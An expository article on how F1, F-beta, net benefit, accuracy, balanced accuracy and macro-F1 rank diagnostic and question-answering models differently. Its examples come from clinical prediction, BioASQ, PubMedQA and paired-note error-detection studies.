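In the clinical-notes study from the previous section, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly the same F1, at 72.2% and 72.5%, calculated from the published precision and recall. But Claude missed about 550 conditions and raised about 300 false alarms, while Llama missed about 410 and raised about 550. If a hospital considers a missed condition five times as bad as a false alarm, Llama does better, with a weighted total of about 2,600 against Claude's 3,050. A research team assembling a clean dataset might count both errors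 equally, and then Claude does better, with about 850 errors against Llama's 960.

### F-beta

Van Rijsbergen's original measure has a setting for users who care more about one kind of error. F-beta is

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

In his description, a user considers recall β times as important as precision. F1 is the version with β = 1. Values above 1 favour recall, and values below 1 favour precision.

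With β = 2, the formula becomes 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP). Model A then scores 300/480 = 0.625 and Model B scores 450/600 = 0.75, so F2 reverses the ranking. The two models tie when β is about 1.26.

Under F-beta, one more detected case offsets (1 + β²)/F-beta − 1 additional false alarms. At Model A's F2 score this number is 7, so finding 30 more clots at three false alarms each raises the score considerably. The number is never below β², so under F2 an extra case always offsets at least four false alarms. Someone who chose F2 to treat a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm would therefore give misses at least double the intended weight.

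F-beta lets evaluators raise or lower the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed diagnosis, but that number still changes with the model's score. For a missed clot to count as much as ten false alarms, β would have to be about 2.1 for a model with an F-beta score of 0.5 and about 3.0 for one that scores 0.9.

### Net benefit

Net benefit starts with the price and then computes the score. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe it as the most common measure of clinical usefulness in studies of prediction models:

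net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

N is the number of patients, and t is the lowest probability of disease at which acting is worthwhile. If a missed diagnosis is as bad as c false alarms, the weight on false alarms, t/(1 − t), is 1/c. For example, if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, t is 1/11 and the weight is 1/10.

With c = 10, the embolism test gives

- Model A: 60/1,000 − (20/1,000)/10 = 0.058
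- Model B: 90/1,000 − (110/1,000)/10 = 0.079

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. Model B is as useful as a test that finds 79 clots in 1,000 patients with no false alarms, and Model A is as useful as one that finds 58. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which is 0.1 here.

Two policies that need no model serve as baselines. Scanning nobody always has a net benefit of zero. Scanning everybody finds all 100 clots but produces 900 false alarms.

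| Harm of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold t | Model A | Model B | Scan everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.040 | −0.020 | −0.800 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.053 | 0.053 | −0.200 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.070 |

If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, scanning nobody would be better than using Model B. If a miss were 30 times as bad as a false alarm, scanning everybody would be better than using Model A. Neither problem is visible from the F1 scores, because they are used to compare the models with each other, not with scanning nobody or everybody.

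A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that these graphs commonly include lines for treating all patients and treating none. They are helpful when doctors disagree about c, because a model may have a higher net benefit than the alternatives at every reasonable value of c.

Clinicians can differ widely in how they weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary operation. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, to help surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for extensive surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chose 5% would accept up to 19 unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated that way, while one who chose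 40% would accept up to 1.5.

### Different weights for different models

The statistician David Hand and the computer scientist Peter Christen raised a related objection to F1 in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*. Their task was to decide whether two database records describe the same person, but their proof applies to any yes/no test.

Let Y be the number of positive answers, TP + FP, and let D again be the number of true cases. F1 is then 2TP / (D + Y). Hand and Christen split this into two parts:

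F1 = D/(D + Y) × TP/D + Y/(D + Y) × TP/Y

TP/D is recall and TP/Y is precision. F1 is therefore a weighted average of recall and precision, in which the weight on recall is D/(D + Y). D is the same for every model on a given test, but Y varies, so the weights differ between models.

Model A gives 80 positive answers, so the weight on its recall is 100/180, or 56%. Model B gives 200, so the weight on its recall is 100/300, or 33%. Recall, Model B's strength, therefore counts for less in Model B's score than in Model A's.

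The ranking depends on which model's weights the evaluator applies to both. Model B scores higher with Model A's weights (0.70 to 0.667), but Model A scores higher with Model B's (0.70 to 0.60). Hand and Christen compare scoring each model with its own weights to claiming to be taller than a friend because your height in centimetres is a larger number than the friend's height in inches. In the journal version, *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms* (2018), they call the varying weights a "fundamental flaw".

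The proof and the exchange-rate argument lead to the same complaint, that the relative importance of the two errors in F1 comes from the model's results when it should come from the medical problem. A defender of F1 can fairly reply to the proof that the flaw appears only when someone rewrites a harmonic mean as an arithmetic one. In its original form, F1 treats precision and recall identically for every model, and many other curved formulas would also show shifting weights if rewritten this way. This reply doesn't answer the exchange-rate argument, which doesn't rewrite F1 as an average.

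Hand and Christen suggest adjusting the models' thresholds so that they all give the same number of positive answers. The weights are then the same for every model, which makes the comparison fair and simple. If two models each flag 100 patients, the one that finds more clots must have fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so it is better however serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Many chat models, however, offer no threshold to adjust.

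Their other suggestion is a weighted average of precision and recall with the same fixed weights for every model. This removes the inconsistency but brings back the weakness of a plain average. With equal weights, a model that flagged only one patient, correctly, would score 50.5% despite missing 99 clots.

### The only measure of 32 to fail both criteria

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for medical prediction models against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities does not score better on average than one with the correct probabilities. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria,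 fourteen met one, and only F1 met neither.

A simulation tested the first criterion on patients whose true risks were known, using a decision threshold of 10%. The model with the correct probabilities had an average F1 of 0.500, lower than the 0.559 for a model that understated every patient's risk. Net benefit correctly ranked the first model higher, at 0.231 versus 0.210.

This result arises because a 10% threshold makes a found case worth nine false alarms, whereas F1 makes it worth only three when the score is 0.5. Understating the risks produced fewer positive answers, which raised F1 but was worse for patients under the nine-to-one weighting.

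The same thing happened with real patients. The ADNEX model underestimated the risk of cancer in a group of 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities. At the 10% threshold, F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.756, while net benefit barely moved, from 0.443 to 0.444. The published percentages imply that the corrected model found 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms, or roughly eight for each extra cancer. The 10% threshold allows up to nine, but F1 falls when there are more than 1.4, so anyone judging by F1 would have rejected the correction.

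Van Calster and colleagues add that F1 passes the first criterion if the decision threshold equals the prevalence. This seems to be roughly true by coincidence in their simulation. Lipton and colleagues showed that the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1, which in the simulation is about 28%, close to the prevalence of 30%. But on a test with 10% prevalence and a best F1 of 0.667, the best threshold would be 33%, far above the prevalence.

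On the second criterion, they argue that F1 ignores true negatives and so mixes a statistical description with a hidden judgement about how much each kind of error matters. The hidden judgement is a real problem. The missing true negatives are a weaker objection when all the models take the same test, because the number of healthy patients is then fixed and every additional false alarm means one fewer true negative. Net benefit has no separate term for true negatives either, but it requires the evaluator to state how much a false alarm matters relative to a missed diagnosis.

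Van Calster and colleagues also advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and several other single-number summaries of yes/no answers. Most of the measures they recommend need a probability for each patient, which a chat model that replies only "yes" or "no" does not supply, but net benefit can be calculated from yes/no answers alone. They also accept sensitivity with specificity, or precision with negative predictive value, as a description, provided both figures are reported.

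### Where F1 is still a reasonable choice

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further than these critics and considers F1 unsuitable in most contexts. But the objections are much weaker for some tasks than for others.

F1 suits tasks in which true negatives carry little information or can't be counted. If a model has to list the drugs mentioned in a clinical note, the answer key contains the correct drugs, but there is no definite number of phrases that are not drugs. Specificity and accuracy therefore have no clear meaning, but precision, recall and F1 still work because they don't use true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues exclude such tasks from their criticism and give finding lesions in an image as an example. Christen and colleagues would restrict F1 to problems in which the negative class is of no interest. Diagnosis rarely meets that condition, because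 a correct negative result matters to a healthy person.

Another defence of F1 is that the relative harm of the two errors is often unknown. A benchmark may serve many hospitals with different uses in mind, and Hand and Christen themselves report that doctors find it very hard to put a number on the balance between the two errors. A leaderboard still needs one column to sort by, and F1 at least gives a poor score to a model that achieves high recall or high precision by sacrificing the other. This is a reasonable case for F1 as a rough first sort, but it doesn't make F1 a neutral choice, because F1 counts a miss as 2/F1 − 1 false alarms whether or not anyone intended that. The problem is worse with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of several answer classes and so combines several different weightings.

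F1 is also hard to interpret. Precision is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease, but the harmonic mean of precision and recall is not the probability of any event. *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) rescales F1 into F-star, which equals F1 / (2 − F1), or TP / (TP + FP + FN). Model A's F-star is 60/120 = 0.5, which means that half of the 120 patients who had a clot or were flagged had a clot and were flagged. Model B's is 90/210 = 0.43. F-star is easier to explain than F1, but it always ranks models in the same order, so it doesn't change how much the ranking reflects the harm of a missed clot.

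Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1, which is the most useful remedy and takes almost no extra work. From precision (P), recall (R) and the number of true cases (D), a reader can calculate the number of misses, D × (1 − R), and the number of false alarms, D × R × (1/P − 1). A hospital can then apply its own value of c, even if the people who built the benchmark never considered one.

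## When accuracy misleads on imbalanced test sets

On the embolism test, Model C answers no for every patient, so it finds none of the 100 clots but still has an accuracy of 90%. Model B finds 90 of the clots and has an accuracy of 88%. Anyone who chose between the two on accuracy would pick Model C.

Accuracy counts every error alike, and 900 of the 1,000 questions are about patients without a clot. If p is the prevalence,

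accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

At 10% prevalence, specificity counts nine times as much as recall toward accuracy. Compared with Model C, Model B gains 9 points of accuracy from the 90 clots it finds and loses 11 points from its 110 false alarms.

A model beats the always-no baseline on accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives, that is, if its precision is above 50%. Model A beats the baseline with a precision of 75%, but Model B's precision is only 45%. Precision falls as prevalence falls, so even a good model can fail to beat the baseline on a test set for a rare disease. At 1% prevalence, with the same recall and specificity, Model A's accuracy would be 97.4% and Model C's would be 99%.

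### Balanced accuracy and two-class macro-F1

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recall of each class. In a yes/no test, the recall of the "yes" class is sensitivity and the recall of the "no" class is specificity, so

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Each class has half the weight, however many questions it contains.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. For a yes/no test, the evaluator computes F1 once with "yes" as the positive class and once with "no". The second score is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), so macro-F1 uses the true negatives that ordinary F1 leaves out.

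| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 on "yes" | F1 on "no" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.667 | 0.967 | 0.817 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.889 | 0.600 | 0.929 | 0.765 |
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.474 |

Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 both rank Model C last, but they rank Models A and B differently. Under balanced accuracy, a missed clot lowers the score as much as nine false alarms, because there are nine healthy patients for each sick one. Model B raises only three more false alarms than Model A for each extra clot it finds, so it ranks first by a wide margin. Under macro-F1, at scores near Model A's, finding one more clot offsets only about 1.9 false alarms, so Model A ranks first.

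In balanced accuracy, one missed case counts as much as a fixed number of false alarms for every model on the same test set, whereas in F1 that number can vary between models. But the number in balanced accuracy depends on the proportion of positive cases in the test set, not on harm to patients. It is 99 at 1% prevalence and one at 50%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence as long as sensitivity and specificity hold steady. This makes it easier to compare results from test sets with different shares of sick patients, but it can also hide low precision. At 1% prevalence, Model B would still have a balanced accuracy of 0.889, but only about one in 14 of its yes answers would be correct.

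Accuracy and balanced accuracy also differ in how they score a system that ignores the question. On a yes/no test, such a system has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on average, whether it always gives the same answer or flips a coin. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an example in which a program predicts an AI judge's verdicts on health answers. Always predicting the most common verdict gives an accuracy of 76% to 89%, depending on the test set and on which model wrote the answers, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50 in every case.

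Macro-F1 has no such fixed floor. A system that always gives the more common of two answers scores 0.33 when both are equally common and approaches 0.50 as one becomes dominant. Guessing at random, in proportion to how common each answer is, scores about 0.50. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), in which models match patients' descriptions of their symptoms to one of five specialties, reports both kinds of baseline. Without using the descriptions, always choosing the largest specialty gives a macro-F1 of 7.6%, and choosing at random gives 19.9%. Part of a rise in macro-F1 can therefore come simply from varying the answers.

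### How BioASQ changed its metric

BioASQ is a yearly competition in which computer systems answer biomedical questions written by experts. Until 2017, the organisers ranked systems on yes/no questions by accuracy. The 2015 results, published as BioASQ's *Task 3b*, show how little accuracy could reveal. In the third batch of questions, six systems had an accuracy of 0.9655 and two had 0.0345. These figures equal 28/29 and 1/29, the scores that systems would get by always answering yes and always answering no if 28 of the 29 correct answers were yes. That the systems did this is a strong inference, because the results list only accuracy for these questions. In each of the first four batches, several systems tied for first place.

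In 2018, BioASQ's organisers changed the final metric for yes/no answers to macro-F1. The BioASQ *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that "yes" questions greatly outnumbered "no" questions, and that the organisers would also try to write more "no" questions. The *Task 14B Guidelines* for 2026 still use F1 for yes/no questions.

In the first batch of BioASQ's *Task 6b* in 2018, fifteen systems had identical yes/no scores, the same as a system that always answers yes would get. The only other systems with yes/no scores were a baseline that did poorly on every measure and an entry called "OAQA based system".

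| | Accuracy | F1 on "yes" | F1 on "no" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen systems | 0.6875 | 0.8148 | none | 0.4074 |
| OAQA based system | 0.5938 | 0.6286 | 0.5517 | 0.5901 |

On accuracy, the OAQA system would have finished behind all fifteen. On macro-F1, it came first.

The names of the fifteen entries suggest that they came from about five teams, three of which entered several versions of a system, so they are not fifteen independent failures. Five of the entries gave no answers to the questions that asked for a name or a list. Their builders may have been interested only in the written-summary part of the contest and filled in "yes" as a placeholder.

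BioASQ published scores without the underlying counts, but the scores are enough to reconstruct them. The system that always answers yes had an accuracy of 0.6875, or 22/32, so the batch had 22 "yes" questions and 10 "no" questions. The OAQA system's accuracy of 0.5938 is 19/32, which means 13 errors. If x is the number of "yes" questions it got right, its F1 on "yes" is 2x / (2x + 13). Setting this equal to the published 0.6286 gives x = 11, which leaves 8 correct answers on "no" questions. These counts give an F1 on "no" of 16 / (16 + 13), or 0.5517, which matches the published score.

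| Reconstructed counts | Correct on 22 "yes" questions | Correct on 10 "no" questions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| OAQA based system | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |

The OAQA system performed poorly, answering "yes" to 50% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes". But it answered "yes" to only 20% of the questions whose correct answer was "no", so its answers seem to have depended on the question.

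With only 32 questions, even this could be luck. If the system had assigned its 13 yes answers at random, it would have separated the two groups at least this well about one time in nine. The next two batches make luck less likely. By the same reconstruction, the system answered yes to 36 of 59 "yes" questions and 7 of 24 "no" questions across all three batches. In each batch, it scored below the always-yes systems on accuracy and above them on macro-F1.

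The fourth batch shows that macro-F1 can also overstate performance. An entry called "auth-qa-5" had the same accuracy as always answering yes, 0.6296, but its macro-F1 was 0.5559, compared with 0.3864 for always answering yes. The scores imply that it answered yes to 14 of 17 "yes" questions and 7 of 10 "no" questions, a small difference, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.56. If it had given the same number of "no" answers at random, its macro-F1 would have been about 0.49, so more than half of its macro-F1 lead over always answering yes required no understanding of the questions.

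### PubMedQA: yes, no and maybe

PubMedQA, the set of questions about research abstracts, has a third answer class, "maybe". Its expert-labelled answers are 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe" (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019). The standard test uses 500 of these questions, with 276 "yes", 169 "no" and 55 "maybe" answers.

A system that always answers yes has an accuracy of 276/500, or 55.2%. Its F1 on "yes" is 2 × 276 / (2 × 276 + 224), or 71.1%, and its F1 on each of the other two classes is zero. The average of the three F1 scores is 23.7%, which matches the figure Jin and colleagues give for this baseline.

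Jin and colleagues named both accuracy and macro-F1 as the main metrics, but most later work reported only accuracy. Of the 25 entries on PubMedQA's official leaderboard, the latest from 2024, 22 have no macro-F1. The three exceptions include the human baseline and the 2019 paper's own model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports macro-F1 scores for recent models, a small one trained for the task and Google's larger general model Gemma 4 31B.

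| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| BioBERT, the best model in the 2019 paper | 68.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 with Z-Code++ (2023) | 79.6% | 55.8% |
| Fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model (2026) | 79.6% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 78.4% | 58.6% |
| One human annotator (2019) | 78.0% | 72.2% |

The last three models in the table all have higher accuracy than the human, but their macro-F1 scores are all more than 13 points below the human's. The order of the two 2026 models also reverses between the two metrics, but their confidence intervals overlap on both, so neither order is reliable.

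The "maybe" questions probably explain most of the gap. A model that never answered "maybe" could still reach 89.0% accuracy by getting every other question right, but its macro-F1 could not exceed 63.6%. All the models in the table score below that limit, so they may have got no "maybe" questions right. The human scored above it and must have got some right. F1 scores for each class would show whether the models got any right.

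Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models in September 2026 and found PubMedQA accuracies between 74.8% and 81.6%. Their conclusion that the strongest models exceed the human baseline is true of accuracy, but Li's results suggest that it may not be true of macro-F1. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes PubMedQA as near its ceiling for frontier models. Accuracy has stalled, since GPT-4 with a special prompting method had already reached 82.0% in 2023, but models may still have room to improve on the "maybe" class.

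Some published macro-F1 scores are not comparable with these. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Santhosh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 79.4% and a macro-F1 of 37.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on PubMedQA. With the standard shares of "yes", "no" and "maybe", any set of answers with that accuracy has a macro-F1 of at least 51%. The paper must therefore have used a different sample of questions or a different set of labels, so the low score is not good evidence that the model handles uncertainty badly.

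### A test set with 93% "yes"

PubMedQA also has a large set of questions that a program made from article titles. The program labelled the answer "no" if the title contained a negated verb and "yes" otherwise. Few titles contain one, so 92.8% of the answers are "yes". A model that always answers "yes" would score about 93% on accuracy and 48% on macro-F1.

*DocTalk* (2026) reports results on a yes/no version of PubMedQA with the same share of "yes" answers. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 93.1%, barely above the 92.8% for always answering "yes". Its recall on "yes" questions was 93.0%, which implies that it also got about 94% of the "no" questions right. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 94%, against 50% for the baseline, a difference that a reader who saw only the two accuracy figures could miss.

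After further training, the model's accuracy rose to 97.7%. Recall on "yes" questions rose to 98.3%, but the published figures imply that recall on "no" questions fell to about 90%. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 94%. Accuracy improved so much because "yes" questions had about 13 times the weight of "no" questions in that score.

*DocTalk* uses the Matthews correlation coefficient as its main metric for this reason. It measures the correlation between the model's answers and the key, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The coefficient rose from 0.661 to 0.839 with the extra training, and accuracy also rose. Balanced accuracy did not improve because it weights errors differently. The trained model made far fewer errors in total, but it was more likely to say yes when the answer was no. If a wrong "yes" led doctors to use a treatment that didn't work, the original model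 might be preferable.

### The weight of 55 doubtful answers

Macro-F1 gives each class the same weight, however few questions it has. On PubMedQA, the 55 "maybe" questions determine a third of the score, as much as the 276 "yes" questions, so a few answers can change the score substantially.

Suppose a model never answers "maybe" and gets 240 of the "yes" questions and 158 of the "no" questions right. Its accuracy is 79.6% and its macro-F1 is about 56%, depending slightly on where its errors fall. If it then changes 20 answers to "maybe", fixing ten errors and replacing ten correct "yes" answers, its accuracy stays at 79.6% but its macro-F1 rises to about 65%. That is a large gain for a model whose "maybe" answers are wrong half the time and which still misses 45 of the 55 "maybe" questions.

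The "maybe" labels are also open to doubt. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, most of the research questions could be answered "maybe", because a treatment that works for some patients will fail for others. They therefore use "yes" if the study found a significant difference, even if not everyone benefited, and "maybe" if the finding held only under some conditions or if the question asked about several treatments and only some worked. A model that had not been told these rules could give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong.

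Even annotators who knew the convention disagreed. One read each abstract with its conclusion, and the other read it without. They discussed their disagreements to settle the key and dropped any question on which they could not agree. The annotator who saw the conclusions still matched the final key on only 90.4% of the test questions, with a macro-F1 of 84.2%. The human baseline of 72.2% comes from the other annotator. Helping to settle the key probably inflated that annotator's score, especially on the "maybe" questions, where discussion could most easily have led to either answer. The gap of more than 13 points between humans and models is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

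These are good reasons to distrust small differences in macro-F1 on PubMedQA, but not to ignore rare classes. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), models decided whether evidence supported a scientific claim, contradicted it or was insufficient. Only 7.5% of the claims were contradicted. Llama 3.1 8B had slightly higher accuracy than Qwen3 8B (81.1% against 80.8%) but much lower macro-F1 (72.0% against 79.4%). For someone who wants to catch false claims, a weakness in the rare class could matter much more than 0.3 points of accuracy.

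Uncertain answers can be just as important. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to audit patient records, with "indeterminate" as a possible verdict. All 16 systems gave a definite verdict on indeterminate cases more often than they answered "indeterminate" on cases that could be settled. To measure this kind of error, evaluators should report the uncertain class's precision, recall and number of questions, because macro-F1 averages its score with those of the other classes.

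### When accuracy is enough

Accuracy is a reasonable main metric if the classes are nearly balanced, different errors are about equally serious, and the majority baseline appears beside the score. The Bangla specialty test meets the first and third conditions. Its largest class has about 24% of the test cases, and the majority baseline is 23.6%. The best model had an accuracy of 90.3% and a macro-F1 of 90.2%, so it did far more than repeat the most common answer. Multiple-choice exams are usually nearly balanced too, because the correct options are spread fairly evenly over the letters.

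Some errors can be more serious than others even when the test set is balanced. If half the patients in the embolism test had a clot, Model A would miss 200 clots and raise 11 false alarms. A model with 11 misses and 200 false alarms would have the same accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1.

Reporting the baseline takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the problem in BioASQ's early results. Reporting how often the model gives each answer is also useful. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, reports the share of "yes" and "maybe" answers on PubMedQA alongside accuracy, precision, recall and F1. A "maybe" share near zero would show that the model was treating a three-way question as a two-way one.

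If the classes are unbalanced and one error is much worse than another, the evaluator needs to measure the dangerous error separately. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested models that sorted patients' messages into four levels of urgency. The main metric, macro-F1, gave emergencies a quarter of the weight even though they were less common than milder cases. But macro-F1 doesn't distinguish sending a mild case to hospital from telling someone with an emergency to wait, so the study also reported the share of emergencies each model recognised and how often it rated a message as less urgent than it was.

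## When a high F1 comes from always saying yes

Model C answers no to every patient on the embolism test, and its F1 is zero. A model that answers yes to every patient is just as useless, but it gets a higher score. It finds every clot, so its recall is 100%, and its precision equals the prevalence, p. The harmonic mean of the two is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

| Share of positive cases | F1 of always answering yes |
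|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% (the embolism test) | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 69% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

The 69% row is the BioASQ batch from the previous section, where fifteen entries had exactly this F1 on "yes".

F1 therefore gives a low score to a constant "no" when positive cases are rare, but a high score to a constant "yes" when they are common. A constant "yes" can even have a higher F1 than a useful model, which happens whenever the model's miss rate, 1 − recall, is greater than (1 − p) × specificity. With recall and specificity held fixed, Model A has a lower F1 than a constant "yes" once more than about 59% of the patients have a clot. For Model B, the threshold is about 89%.

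A model that guesses at random also gets a higher F1 the more often it says yes. If it answers yes to a share q of the questions, and the correct answer is yes for a share p, its precision is about p and its recall about q. Its F1 is therefore about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q. When half the correct answers are yes, a model that guesses yes 10% of the time has an F1 of 0.17, and one that guesses yes 90% of the time has an F1 of 0.64. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

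Lipton and colleagues proved that a model with no information maximises its expected F1 by always answering yes, however rare the positive cases are. They note that if a program that tags medical articles with subject headings lacks the information to recognise a rare heading, the threshold that maximises macro-F1 makes it assign that heading frequently.

### Pairs of notes that differ by one sentence

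Tests of error detection in medical notes are especially prone to this problem. Their builders usually add an error to a correct note and keep both versions, so about half the notes are positive.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, used the two versions of each note to separate real detection from a habit of answering yes. The versions describe the same patient and differ by one sentence, which might, for example, name the right bacterium in one and the wrong bacterium in the other. They tested 15 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of them specialised in medicine, on four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each model saw one note at a time and had to quote its evidence and say whether the note contained an error.

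Zhang and Beheshti ran each model on each test in four configurations, for 240 runs in total. They used two prompts, one asking for an ordinary clinical review and a "conservative" one telling the model to prefer "no error" when the note was ambiguous. They ran each prompt once with the model always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness.

A pair has four possible outcomes:

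| | Model clears the correct note | Model flags the correct note |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the faulty note | Both correct | Flags both |
| Model clears the faulty note | Clears both | Both wrong |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the first cell. A model that tosses a fair coin for each note gets both right 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. A model that always answers "error" mislabels every correct note, so its both-correct rate is zero, even though its F1 is 0.67 when half the notes are faulty.

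The both-correct rate cannot exceed the lower of sensitivity and specificity. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the faulty note and clears the correct one, so it cannot get more pairs right than the number of faulty notes it flags or the number of correct notes it clears.

Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, caught 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones. Its both-correct rate therefore could not exceed 7.2%, and it was in fact 4.6%. With the ordinary prompt, the model flagged every note in one of the English test sets.

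Scoring related questions together is an older idea. For example, *Worse than Random?* (2024) took 118 VQA-RAD questions about medical images whose answer was "yes" and paired each with a question whose answer was "no". Accuracy dropped across the models tested.

### High F1, few correct pairs

Thirteen of the 15 models had an average both-correct rate below 25%. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B, at 28.0%, and UltraMedical 70B, at 25.7%. F1 made the models look much better. In 178 of the 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was 0.6 or lower.

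An F1 above 0.5 is less impressive beside the score for always answering "error", which follows from the number of faulty notes in each set:

| Test set | Always "error" | Highest F1 in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Test (English) | 0.685 | 0.690 |
| MedErrBench (English) | 0.667 | 0.774 |
| MedErrBench (Chinese) | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| MedRECT (Japanese) | 0.784 | 0.801 |

On three of the four sets, the best run's F1 was less than 0.02 higher than the F1 from always answering yes. The highest F1 in the study, 0.801, came from a model that flagged 87% of the notes.

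Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, the share of notes a model flagged correlated at +0.85 with F1 and −0.49 with the both-correct rate. The first correlation is close to what the guessing formula predicts. When models can barely distinguish faulty notes from correct ones, F1 mostly measures how often they flag a note.

On three of the four test sets, none of the top three models by F1 was among the top three by both-correct rate. On MS-Test, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates. The table gives averages over the four configurations, with F1 and balanced accuracy calculated from the published runs.

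| MS-Test | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.68 | 0.51 | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.51 | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 22.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 20.3% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 0.49 | 0.60 | 24.3% |

A hospital choosing by F1 would pick one of the first three models, which flagged about 95% of all notes. The English MedErrBench set was the exception to this pattern, with two models in both top threes.

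When a model flagged both versions of an MS-Test note, its quotation from the faulty one matched the planted error about 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a randomly chosen sentence. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models can locate the relevant sentence but fail to judge it correctly. However, the models may just be quoting sentences that stand out, as Zhang and Beheshti partly concede. A sentence that states the diagnosis is a natural one to quote whether or not it is wrong.

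### What "below chance" means for a pair

A both-correct rate below 25% does not show that a model is worse than a coin. The two notes are nearly identical, so a model that overlooks the changed sentence will tend to give the same answer twice, getting one note right and one wrong. If it always does this, its both-correct rate is zero. A coin does better only because its two answers are independent. In the study, models got both notes right about 27% less often than expected from their sensitivity and specificity if the two answers were independent.

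It is fairer to compare the pairs a model gets entirely right with the pairs it gets entirely wrong, because coin flips would produce as many of one as the other. For any model, the both-correct rate minus the both-wrong rate equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. MedGemma 27B had a sensitivity of 61.2% and a specificity of 56.0%, a difference of about 17 points. Its both-correct rate was 23.1%, so its both-wrong rate was about 6%. It therefore got both answers right about four times as often as it got both wrong, even though its both-correct rate was "below chance". For Gemma 3-4B, the same calculation gives 4.6% both correct and about 3% both wrong, which is hardly better than guessing.

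Like F1, the both-correct rate thus depends on a model's bias as well as its ability to detect errors. Its advantage is that a strong bias towards either yes or no lowers it, whereas a bias towards yes can raise F1.

### How far the finding reaches

All 15 models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Zhang and Beheshti also ran one commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on MS-Test. It did not show the bias, and its both-correct rate of 42.3% and balanced accuracy of 0.69 were well ahead of every open model's. But its F1 was only 0.66, which ranked it below Gemma 3-4B (0.68) and below always answering "error" (0.685).

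The prompts contained no worked examples, and better prompts might help. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) used automatic prompt optimisation on models including GPT-5 and reported state-of-the-art results on MEDEC, the benchmark MS-Test comes from. The planted errors were also all substitutions, so the study did not test whether models notice findings that a doctor left out of a note.

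The gap between F1 and the both-correct rate narrows as models improve. If balanced accuracy is 0.9, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.8, so the both-correct rate must be at least 80%. The problem is serious mainly when balanced accuracy is around 0.5 to 0.6, as it was for most of these runs.

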